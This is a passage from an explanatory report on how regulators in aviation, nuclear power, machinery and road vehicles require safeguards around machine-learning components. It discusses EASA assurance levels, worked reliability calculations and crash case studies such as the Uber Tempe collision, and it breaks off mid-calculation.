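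A system's level of authority does not reliably show how dangerous it is. A Level 1 display that shows the runway in the wrong place could kill everyone on an airliner in cloud, while a Level 3 drone over an empty field might harm nobody. EASA therefore also assigns each system a development assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, as it does for other aircraft systems. The authority level and the assurance level together determine which EASA objectives the manufacturer has to meet.

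The scale also assumes that a person with an override can use it. EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Its concept paper rules out systems that could make people so reliant that they can no longer oversee the system.

### The limit on assurance levels

EASA will initially accept learned components no higher than level C, which is for functions whose failure would be major. If the component learned from unlabeled data, the limit is D. EASA explains that it has little experience using its own guidance, and that engineers do not yet have methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

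A maker also can't lower the level by splitting the component. EASA uses the term "constituent" for a bounded group of hardware and software that contains at least one trained model, along with the conventional processing before and after it. Engineers assign a level to the whole constituent, and no item inside it may have a lower level. Two networks in one constituent therefore can't each take level D to meet a level C requirement.

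Engineers may still be able to split the assurance requirement between an AI/ML constituent and a component outside it. Under ARP4754A, a network at level C and an independent conventional monitor at level A could together meet the requirement for a catastrophic function. The other permitted pattern needs two members at level B, and neither could be a network. A stricter reading of EASA's wording would forbid any reduction in level for a network, which would exclude networks from catastrophic functions. EASA's instruction to allocate levels "down to the AI/ML constituent level" supports allowing this split, but a manufacturer would need EASA to confirm it.

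For a hazardous function, ARP4754A also allows two independent members at level C. In principle, both could be neural networks, but the manufacturer would have to show that their errors are uncorrelated. When researchers have tested image networks in pairs, the two networks have usually made many of the same errors.

### A probability for learned errors

Aircraft engineers normally calculate failure probabilities for hardware but not for software. EASA makes an exception for learned components, such as neural networks. If the safety assessment has to be quantitative, the manufacturer must use the network's measured performance to estimate cautiously how often each type of failure will occur.

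This estimate is one result of learning assurance, EASA's name for the planned work that shows developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The work covers the choice of data, the training, and tests of whether the network performs well on new inputs and tolerates small changes in them. For the estimate, engineers can start with the error rate on the data used in development and add a bound on how much worse the network might do on new data, called the generalization gap:

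error rate in use ≤ error rate in development + generalization gap

Suppose a network misplaces the runway in 0.2% of development images, and its error rate on new images is at most 0.3 percentage points higher. Engineers would then assume errors in up to 0.5% of new images. Suppose also that conventional software processes the network's output and accepts a runway position only after three matching images. If errors in different images were independent, the software would accept a wrong position about once in 8 million attempts. But three images taken within a second are nearly identical, so a network that is wrong about the first will probably be wrong about all three, and the true rate could be close to 0.5%.

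The bound is also an average, so a network could meet it easily while failing on most approaches into low sun. EASA asks engineers to look for conditions in which errors cluster, and then change the design or restrict its use. It also concedes that connecting probabilities in machine learning with those in safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

### Staying within the approved conditions

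A network's test results apply only to conditions like those in the tests. EASA asks makers to define both an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the learned constituent. The system must be able to detect inputs outside either domain. If an input is outside only the constituent's domain, other functions must keep delivering the intended behavior. If it is outside the system's domain, the system can't deliver that behavior, and alerts and procedures must keep the flight safe.

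Some limits are easy to monitor. A landing aid approved only for daylight can check the time and the sun's position. Checking whether a camera image is like those used in training is much harder. EASA suggests an out-of-distribution detector for this, but the National Academies explain that such detectors can't be perfect because a network learns to represent only the features it needs for its training task. A network trained to tell runways from grass, for example, may represent little more than the difference between pavement and grass. A taxiway is also pavement, so a detector that uses the network's internal signals might not flag it as unfamiliar.

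Monitoring continues after approval. The maker has to decide which flight data to record, set performance thresholds, and check whether the original assumptions still hold. Monitoring can reveal a gradual decline, such as more errors after an airport replaces its lights, but it can't stop the first dangerous error.

EASA accepts that engineers may be unable to explain a network well enough to meet every objective. It calls dealing with the remaining risk "AI safety risk mitigation", which can include changes to the system's architecture. This mitigation may compensate for gaps in learning assurance or in explanations of how the network works, but it can't replace the safety assessment. For example, if nobody fully understands why a network misplaces runways, the manufacturer could add a monitor but would still have to work out how those errors affect the airplane.

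### From guidance to European rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. According to EASA, they contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. They initially cover the areas of aviation that the act identifies, and EASA intends to extend the framework to others later. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as technology-neutral and covering subjects including transparency, human oversight and safety throughout the system's life. The proposal keeps the classification by authority and adds the effect on safety as a criterion.

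Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA has not yet published a second proposal with requirements for each area of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). Comments on it closed on August 12.

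### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. The distinction matters because a fixed network is still the one that was tested, even a year later. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses, gain experience, and work within existing safety requirements and industry standards as far as possible.

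The FAA's roadmap is a plan for developing policy and has no equivalent of EASA's ceiling at level C. That doesn't make a level B network easier to get approved in the United States, because its maker would still have to satisfy section 25.1309 and persuade the FAA that its evidence was adequate, without a published list of objectives. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that both agencies are still developing guidance to adapt existing standards. EASA's position is clearer for manufacturers but would exclude even an unusually well-tested network, while the FAA's position leaves more to negotiation over each project.

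### The joint industry standard

EUROCAE and SAE are leading work on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA is also taking part. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, describes a W-shaped process made up of two Vs. The first V covers design and validation. In the second, engineers implement the trained network on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. The second V matters because a flight computer may round numbers differently from the computer used for training.

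The standard draws heavily on DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, and regulators are expected to accept it as a way to comply with their rules. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), a video series by members of the working group, covers formal methods and the connection with ARP4761A, the existing practice for aircraft safety assessment. This suggests that engineers will still work out how many safeguards a system needs in the ordinary safety assessment.

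EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* identifies it as Draft 7. EUROCAE first aimed to publish the standard by the end of 2025 and later listed the date as June 30, 2026. As of early October 2026, the standard does not appear to have been published. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), an August paper on a learned system that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight, still cites the consultation draft.

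### Compressing collision-avoidance tables

The strongest proofs about a learned aircraft function come from collision avoidance. ACAS X is a family of systems that issue advisories for avoiding other aircraft, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance the best advisory for each combination of distance, direction, speed and other measurements, and stored the results in a table. The raw table is hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced table for horizontal turns exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

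Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table in less memory. An error in such a network could direct an aircraft toward the one it should avoid. Reluplex, an early verification program, checked ten properties of the networks, such as whether they gave suitable advice in a defined range of encounters. A proof covers every input in that range, which testing can't do. But the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and checking ten properties doesn't show that the network matches the table everywhere else.

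A "safety net" closes that gap by keeping the parts of the table that the network gets wrong:

1. Engineers divide the possible encounters into small boxes.
2. For each box, a verification program tries to prove that the network can give only the advisory in the table.
3. Where the proof fails, engineers store the table's entry.
4. In flight, the system looks for a stored entry first and uses the network only if there is none.

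An earlier study applied this method to 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. One network agreed with the table 95.4% of the time. The stored corrections took up 162 kilobytes, and the network about 122 megabytes. Christensen and colleagues instead compared their networks with every entry in the tables of two simplified systems. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and stored corrections covered the rest. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

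This second method establishes agreement only at the points in the table. Real aircraft are usually between those points, so engineers also have to justify what the system does there. The full tables can be up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones, and nobody has yet shown that the method works as well at that size.

Within those limits, the safety argument does not depend on the network's accuracy. A less accurate network needs more stored corrections, but the advice stays the same. Any mistakes in the original table remain, and a wrong position for the other aircraft will still produce wrong advice. The approach also requires a correct answer for every input, and no table of such answers exists for camera images of runways.

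### Cameras for traffic and landing

EASA has studied the camera problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed visual aids for pilots. Their first study, in 2020, used landing guidance as its example, and their second, in 2021, used the detection of other aircraft. EASA later included the landing system and an automatic taxiing project with Boeing as use cases in its concept paper.

When it summarized its AI work in September 2026, EASA did not mention a certified product of either kind.

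### A runway detector that is confidently wrong

Suppose an airliner has a forward camera and a neural network that marks the four corners of the runway in each image. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate how far the airplane is from the correct approach path. The network can fail in two main ways. It can find no runway, in which case the guidance disappears and the crew can climb away and try again. More dangerously, it can mark a parallel taxiway as the runway with high confidence.

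People make this mistake too. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The airplane descended to about 60 feet before it began to climb. US investigators found that the crew had not tuned the radio landing aid, which would have shown that the airplane was not lined up with the runway.

The severity of the network's error depends on how the crew uses the guidance. The table gives a plausible classification.

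| Use | Severity of confident wrong guidance | Level required | Acceptable to EASA with the network alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot lands by eye in clear daylight and uses the guidance as a cross-check | Major | C | Yes |
| Autopilot follows the guidance while the pilot watches the runway | Hazardous | B | No |
| Autopilot lands in fog | Catastrophic | A | No |

The middle row is the most open to dispute because its classification depends on the pilot noticing the error in time. Boeing made the same assumption about MCAS on the 737 MAX. Unless realistic simulator trials show that pilots do notice in time, "catastrophic" would be the safer classification.

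A conventional monitor can catch the taxiway error by comparing the network's result with satellite navigation and a surveyed map of the runway. If the satellite position can be wrong by 10 meters and the network is normally accurate to within 5, the monitor must tolerate differences of up to 15 meters to avoid false alarms. A taxiway 150 meters from the runway would produce a difference of at least 135 meters, which the monitor would easily detect.

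The same monitor could miss a smaller error. If the network places the runway's centerline 20 meters too far to one side, an opposite error in the satellite position could reduce the measured difference to 10 meters. An airplane with wheels 4 meters either side of its own centerline would then touch down with one set 24 meters from the runway's center, off the pavement of a 45-meter-wide runway, whose edge is at 22.5 meters. The monitor therefore protects against choosing the wrong strip, but not against this sideways error. Engineers would need a more accurate reference, such as the radio beam of an instrument landing system, or a pilot who can see the runway.

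The warning must also come early enough for the airplane to clear any aircraft on the taxiway. An airliner flying at 70 meters per second on a standard 3-degree approach descends about 3.7 meters every second. If the crew takes three seconds to react and the airplane sinks another 10 meters before it climbs, it loses about 21 meters after the warning. The tail of a large airliner on the taxiway can be almost 20 meters high, so the monitor would have to give the warning at a height of at least 40 meters.

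### What remains when the network is wrong

A diagram of this system might show six safeguards: the network's confidence score, an out-of-distribution detector, software that tracks the runway from image to image, a second network using the same camera, the navigation monitor and the pilot. Without further evidence, at most the last two count as safeguards against the taxiway error. The confidence score is high, the taxiway resembles the pavement in the training images and appears in every frame, and the second network may choose it too.

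| Conditions | Navigation monitor | Pilot's own view | Safeguards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, satellite navigation working | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Clear day, satellite signal jammed | No | Yes | 1 |
| Fog, satellite navigation working | Yes | No | 1 |
| Fog, satellite signal jammed | No | No | 0 |

In the last row, one wrong output from the network could destroy the airplane. If the satellite signal were lost, the monitor could check the network only at airports with a radio landing aid. Elsewhere, the system would have to withdraw its guidance immediately. This undermines one of the main reasons for using the camera, since a learned runway detector is most attractive when conventional navigation is unavailable.

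In fog, the one remaining safeguard, the monitor, may be enough if it catches enough of the network's errors. Suppose the network confidently chooses the wrong strip on 1 in 10,000 approaches, and each flight lasts two hours. That is one error in 20,000 flight hours. To meet the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the monitor could miss no more than 1 in 50,000 of those errors. If engineers instead assumed an error on every approach, the monitor could miss no more than 2 in a billion. Conventional equipment that reliable could probably guide the landing without the network.

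EASA's method permits giving the network some credit for telling runways from taxiways. About 30,000 approaches without mistaking a taxiway for the runway would support an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But suppose the rate is 1 in 10,000 and only 1 approach in 100 is to a runway with a taxiway that the network could mistake for it. The network would then choose the taxiway on 1 in 100 approaches to those runways, and the monitor would have to miss the error 100 times less often to give passengers there the protection that the average rate implies.

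The network would be better used to check the conventional guidance. If the satellite signal were false and the camera showed no runway ahead, the system could warn the crew to climb away. The network's mistakes would then mostly cause unnecessary second approaches, which carry some risk but much less than landing on a taxiway.

### Whether aviation sets a number for AI

The only fixed number of safeguards that applies to the runway detector comes from the ordinary rule for large airplanes, which bans single failures that cause a catastrophe. A confident mistake by the detector may not count as a failure under this rule. The FAA's guidance separates failures from errors in requirements or design, and a network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway may be working exactly as its training made it work. If the mistake is only an error, a manufacturer could argue that the ban doesn't apply and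 that rigorous development is enough.

In Europe, the ceiling at level C currently blocks that argument. A catastrophic function needs at least one member at level A or two at level B, and no learned component can be assigned either level. The ceiling therefore in effect requires at least one conventional safeguard, though EASA never states that number. EASA plans to revisit the ceiling as experience grows, so this requirement could disappear without anyone deciding that a conventional safeguard is unnecessary.

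The military's guidance on known software defects is stricter about the number of independent safeguards. It would rate the risk as medium with two left, as on the clear day, and as serious with one left, as in fog. Civil regulators could accept the foggy case if the monitor's failure rate were low enough.

Leaving the number to the safety assessment lets engineers consider how good each safeguard is and which errors it can catch. A fixed number could mislead because the monitor above, for example, is a safeguard against one error but not another. But for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, it would be sensible to also require at least one safeguard that uses no learned component and works whenever the function is in use. That would rule out automatic landings in fog that rely on the camera alone. It would also rule out some systems that have no conventional check, and EASA points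 out that certain AI applications offer safety improvements that conventional methods can't. Makers seeking an exception could be required to show that flights would be safer with the system than without it.

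## Machine learning in nuclear plants, machinery and road vehicles

Like aviation regulators, the regulators of nuclear plants, machinery and road vehicles do not specify how many safeguards a learned component needs. But they expect very different equipment around it. Much of the difference depends on whether the machine can quickly reach a safe state and whether a conventional device can detect the danger.

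### Separate protection systems in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers try to make each level of defense reliable, but they also assume it will fail and provide another, sufficiently independent level to limit the consequences. *Principles relating to the digital instrumentation and control design approach* (2017), from France's nuclear safety institute IRSN, describes how this works in the EPR, a European reactor design. One control system runs the plant in normal conditions, another shuts down the reactor and starts emergency equipment, and a third brings the plant to a safe state after an accident. Operators normally work from computer screens but have non-computerized controls in case the screens fail.

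The non-computerized controls are useful because they are simple. A relay is about a centimeter across, which limits how many a system can hold and therefore how complicated its logic can be. An integrated circuit holds millions or billions of equivalent parts. Digital systems can therefore calculate more and detect most of their own hardware failures, which reduces random failures. But IRSN warns that they also make design faults more likely, which increases systematic failures.

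In its safety assessment principles, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises against claiming a common-cause failure rate below 1 in 100,000 demands for identical channels, and a complex system may warrant a higher rate. Suppose a reactor's shutdown function may fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands. Under ONR's limit, identical channels could not meet that target, however many there were. Two different systems could meet it if one failed on 1 in 10,000 demands, the other failed on 1 in 1,000, and their failures were independent.

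A reactor needs cooling to stay safe after it shuts down, because radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% or 7% of full power immediately afterwards. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed when an earthquake struck. The plant had redundant backup generators, but nearly all of them were within reach of the tsunami that followed. It flooded most of the generators and electrical panels, and three reactor cores melted.

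### How AI could weaken that protection

An AI component can make a plant less safe even if it has no connection to the protection systems. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI that analyzes a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can force the reactor to shut down. If the number of shutdown demands rises from one a year to three, the expected number of failed shutdowns also triples, even though every safeguard is as reliable as before.

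Replacing one of the two protection systems with AI would be worse. In the example above, if engineers replaced the system that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands with a neural network and could claim no credit for the network, the calculated chance of a failed shutdown would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. An AI that cleaned up sensor readings for both systems could be worse still, because one wrong reading could stop both from acting.

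AI can also make operators a less effective safeguard. Reactor operators can memorize the logic of conventional circuits and notice when one isn't working as expected. They are trained to trust their instruments because those instruments are predictable. The three regulators warn that operators might extend the same trust to an AI that is usually right and stop checking it.

The regulators sort uses of AI by how independently the AI acts and how much its failure would matter. Their paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, but it shows where they see the most difficulty:

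| | Person can check the output before use | Little or no time for a person to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Most flexibility | AI needs upkeep so that its performance doesn't decline |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Thorough checking needed, as when AI helps design a safety system | AI must work properly, or a more robust system must deal with its failure |

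The bottom-right case is the hardest because no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, according to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC. The regulators suggest that trust in the system may have to rest on the equipment around the AI. For example, a conventional controller could restrict an AI to opening a coolant valve between 40% and 60%. If every setting in that range is safe, a poor choice by the AI won't cause an accident.

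That argument becomes harder when the AI controls several things. If it sets two valves, either valve may be safe at 40% when the other is at 60%, but both at 40% would provide too little cooling. Engineers have to show that every combination the AI can set is safe, and that the order and speed of its changes are safe too.

### What credit a British study would allow

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's study for ONR, is blunter than the regulators' paper. It finds that, for all but the simplest applications, engineers currently can't show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software. A plant that wants to use AI must therefore argue that:

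- the plant can tolerate any mistake the AI makes,
- other equipment or people will prevent its mistakes from causing harm, or
- the AI reduces other risks by more than it adds.

The last argument follows from British law, which requires operators to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". It is the only one of the three that can justify AI without a safeguard against every dangerous error. The regulators' joint paper gives the example of a robot that handles radioactive material inside a sealed glove box. The robot might damage the box, but workers would receive less radiation. This is persuasive only if the robot is also compared with the other options, such as a remote-controlled arm, which might give workers the same low dose without the risk of AI errors.

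Adelard distinguishes four roles for AI, and the safeguards become harder to provide as the AI gains authority.

| Role | Example | Main protection against an AI error |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Summarizes plant data | Operator has other sources and time to consult them |
| Advice | Suggests maintenance | Operator must actively accept the suggestion |
| Limited control | Adjusts flow through one pipe | Conventional limits, with an operator who can intervene |
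| Full autonomy | Robot plans its own route and tasks | Physical confinement, or a task with no effect on safety |

A system that only gives information can still cause harm, for example by leaving out an important alarm, which is harder for an operator to notice than a wrong number. The study recommends working out how to assure the first three roles before attempting full autonomy.

Adelard also finds a practical problem with monitors. Nuclear engineers would like a conventional system to take over when the AI fails. But they would often use AI only because a conventional system couldn't do the job, so a person may be the only suitable backup. The monitor may have the same difficulty recognizing the AI's mistakes. Adelard advises against treating an AI's confidence scores as probabilities.

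Its companion document, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), therefore considers whether anyone could detect a failure as well as how much harm it could do:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures detectable** | Low risk | Low | Medium |
| **Failures undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

These grades compare uses of AI and do not estimate how often accidents will happen. Adelard left out frequency because it is hard to determine for an AI.

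One example in the route map is an AI that can shut down a plant, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. The AI might recognize the early signs of a coolant leak and order a shutdown before the pressure reaches the conventional system's limit. If it misses the leak, the conventional system still acts at that limit. Engineers therefore don't need to count on the AI in the safety calculation, and the plant may still benefit from an earlier shutdown. The main drawback is false shutdowns, which interrupt power and put stress on other equipment.

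An AI that could *block* a shutdown might prevent some false alarms, but a wrong decision would disable the conventional protection system when the plant needed it. A drawing of either arrangement would show an AI and a conventional system, but the conventional system is an independent safeguard only in the first.

Using several AI units doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Adelard considers replacing one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones, so that a single crash does less harm. If all the vehicles run the same network, one mistake can affect the whole fleet. Small differences in training would not remove errors that come from wrong data, and developers would have to test every version. Vehicles with very different networks might also react to one another in ways that neither network could predict.

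Uses of machine learning in nuclear plants are still mostly plans. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which British regulators and nuclear companies examined two uses of computer vision. They found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation, but the report is not a formal regulatory position. ONR also notes that few nuclear installations use AI in operation, particularly for safety-related functions. Adelard estimates that the industry is early in a research phase that should take one to two years, and that more complex systems are three to ten years away.

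### Europe's new rules for machinery

A factory machine is usually easier to make safe than a reactor, because it can stop. Engineers can put a light curtain, a row of light beams, in front of a press and stop the press when a hand breaks a beam. They calculate how far away to put the curtain from the speed of the hand and the time the press needs to stop:

minimum distance = hand speed × total stopping time + allowance for reaching through

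International machinery standards assume a hand speed of 2 meters per second at short range. If a light curtain and press together take 0.2 seconds to detect a hand and stop, the hand can travel 40 centimeters before the press stops. A camera with a neural network that took 0.1 seconds longer than the curtain would need another 20 centimeters of clearance, even if it never made a mistake.

A light curtain can't help if the worker's hands must be close to the blade. Some table saws detect contact without AI by passing a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin changes the signal, and a brake stops the blade within thousandths of a second. A camera that distinguishes hands from wood could act before contact, but it might fail to recognize a hand in an unusual glove. Engineers could use the camera to prevent most contacts and keep the electrical brake for those it misses, although a thick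 glove could also prevent the saw from detecting skin.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027. An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before their makers can sell them. This requirement also applies to machines with such systems built in, but the body assesses only those systems. Makers of many other machines can do the assessment themselves.

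The regulation also restricts what the machine can learn and do:

- A control system with self-evolving behavior must keep the machine within its defined task and space for movement.
- Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems of this kind must record data about their safety decisions, and the machine must keep the data for a year.

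The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear how the rules apply to a network that developers train once and then freeze. A maker could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves. An assessor could reply that training produced the network's behavior, and that a frozen network can overlook a hand as easily as one that is still learning. The assessor's reading makes more sense for safety, because freezing a network prevents new errors but doesn't remove existing ones.

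None of these provisions requires a second safeguard for a learned component. The general rules for control systems may require one indirectly, because they prohibit designs in which a fault or an error in the control logic leads to a hazardous situation. If an assessor treats the camera's failure to detect a hand as such an error, a saw that relies only on its camera would not comply. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for machine controls, more specifically requires that no single fault cause the loss of the safety function in categories 3 and 4. Two cameras running the same network could meet that requirement if one camera broke, but both would miss a hand in a glove unfamiliar to the network.

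### Redundancy in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults inside the system or in its surroundings. Developers can achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require redundancy. It also does not specify how many backups a system needs or how to test whether they are independent. Two copies of the same network could therefore count as redundancy under the article while giving almost no protection against a mistake they share.

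As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act classed AI as high-risk if it served as a safety component in machinery or certain other products, but only if EU law required an outside assessment of the product. It left cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, but the European Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws.

The EU has since delayed the high-risk requirements through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). High-risk uses that the act itself lists, such as AI for hiring, now have until December 2, 2027 to comply. AI in products that other EU laws regulate has until August 2, 2028. The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply to a new learned safety component well before Article 15 could.

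### Why a car can't simply switch off

A car that switches off on a highway is still moving and may have nobody ready to steer. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in lane on such roads while the driver does something else. It initially limited the system to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 countries that apply it have been able to allow up to 130 km/h. If the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s².

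At 130 km/h, or about 36 meters per second, the distances are:

Waiting for the driver: 36.1 × 10 = 361 meters

Braking to a stop: 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 meters

The car travels more than half a kilometer in about 19 seconds. Its steering, brakes, power supply and perception have to keep working throughout, or backups have to replace them. The system may begin the maneuver immediately after a severe failure, but it still needs nine seconds of controlled braking.

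Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates cars with no driver to take over. Its 2021 safety report describes a second computer that runs in the background and can stop the car if the main one fails. The cars also have a second braking system, backup steering with a separate power supply, and independent power for critical systems. A separate collision-avoidance system monitors the road immediately ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the main system misses an object. Most of these backups protect against equipment failure, and only the collision-avoidance system is meant to catch perception errors.

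Moving to a safe state can itself cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side collision, but here the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull out of traffic.

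A stopped car can also block traffic. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. The staff could help a single car quickly, but according to Waymo, the outage produced a surge of requests, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

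### What UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 specifies what the car must do, but not how many sensors or backup channels it needs. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must detect vehicles at least 46 meters ahead. The manufacturer must also analyze failures and explain how the design handles them. Accepted ways include redundancy with a separate system and falling back to a reduced function.

A different rule, UN Regulation No. 171, has applied since September 2024 to systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer can rely on the driver to supervise, but must monitor whether the driver is paying attention. A company that removes the driver has to replace that safeguard.

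In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation for automated driving and sent it to its parent forum for a vote that was due in June. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to manage safety throughout development, present a structured safety argument, pass tests, and report problems once the cars are in use. The cars would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft leaves the number of safeguards to be settled in the safety argument, as aircraft regulators do for AI.

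In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no government safety approval is needed before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Two companies can therefore put very different sensor designs on the same roads.

### Separate sensors or cameras alone

Waymo's sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 LiDAR units. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving technology, separates the sensors more strictly. One channel uses only cameras and another only radar and LiDAR, and each builds its own model of the surroundings. Mobileye argues that this greatly reduces the test driving needed, because each channel can be much less reliable than the two together.

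Mobileye's argument is sound only to the extent that the channels' errors are independent, but in the measurements described earlier, the errors of camera and LiDAR detectors overlapped much more than they would by chance.

Tesla, by contrast, has reduced the types of sensor in its cars. According to its support pages, it stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America in 2021 and began to remove ultrasonic sensors in 2022, relying on cameras and neural networks instead. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors can reduce safety because the car has to choose between them when they disagree.

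The objection describes a real problem, but it doesn't justify removing a sensor in every case. If a camera shows an empty road and radar detects an obstacle, the car can slow down while it collects more evidence. Some of that braking will be unnecessary and can cause rear-end collisions. Musk's argument would be strong if those collisions did more harm than radar prevents by detecting obstacles, but judging that requires data on both.

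In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. A low sun can impair every camera facing it, so the number of cameras is a poor measure of protection against glare. Opening the investigation did not establish that radar or LiDAR would have prevented the crashes. The drivers were also supposed to supervise the system and should have slowed down.

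Earlier that year, NHTSA had reached a firmer conclusion about Tesla's simpler Autopilot system, finding that its measures for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for what the system allowed. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. A safety argument that counted those drivers as a full safeguard would have overstated the protection they provided.

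Separate sensors don't protect against mistakes in the software that uses their data. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole in Phoenix. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given the pole too low a damage score, and recalled 672 cars to change their software. The car had several ways to sense a pole, but they all sent data to a planner that didn't treat it as a serious obstacle.

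| Problem | Camera, radar and LiDAR | Cameras alone |
|---|---|---|
| One camera breaks | Other sensors cover much of the area | Overlapping cameras may cover it |
| Low sun ahead | Radar and LiDAR can still detect many objects | All forward cameras may be affected |
| Planner undervalues an obstacle | No extra protection | No extra protection |
| Attentive driver supervises | May catch any of these errors | May catch any of these errors |

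The separate-sensor design is stronger for a driverless car because it removes a shared cause of failure that is known to occur. A reviewer should still count the three sensors as one safeguard if a single program combines their data and can ignore an object that two of them detected.

### Counting the safeguards in Tempe

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 appeared to have several safeguards. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined them in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had not designed its software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path.

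| Safeguard | State at the time | Would it count against this error? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's hard braking | Suppressed for one second after the software recognized the danger | No, it relied on the same perception software |
| Warning to the operator | Sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact | No, for the same reason |
| Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking | Switched off while Uber's system was driving | Yes, if active |
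| Operator behind the wheel | Present, but watching a television show on a phone | Yes, if attentive |
| Second operator | Removed about five months earlier | Partly, depending on the person's duties |
| Uber's checks on operators, using an inside camera | Available, but rarely used | Only indirectly, by keeping the operator attentive |

A diagram could have shown six safeguards, but at most one of those in place that night was independent of Uber's software, and it depended on a person who was not watching the road. Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and because the systems were not designed to work together.

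The NTSB reports that Volvo simulated its own braking system in 20 variations of the crash. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. A manufacturer's simulations of its own product are weaker evidence than a physical test, but these suggest that the most useful independent safeguard was already installed in the car.

Uber suppressed hard braking because false alarms might have made the car brake dangerously for no reason. The software recognized an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. At about 43 miles per hour, or 19.2 meters per second, the car was then roughly 23 meters away. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², and the brakes had needed no time to respond, its speed at impact would have been:

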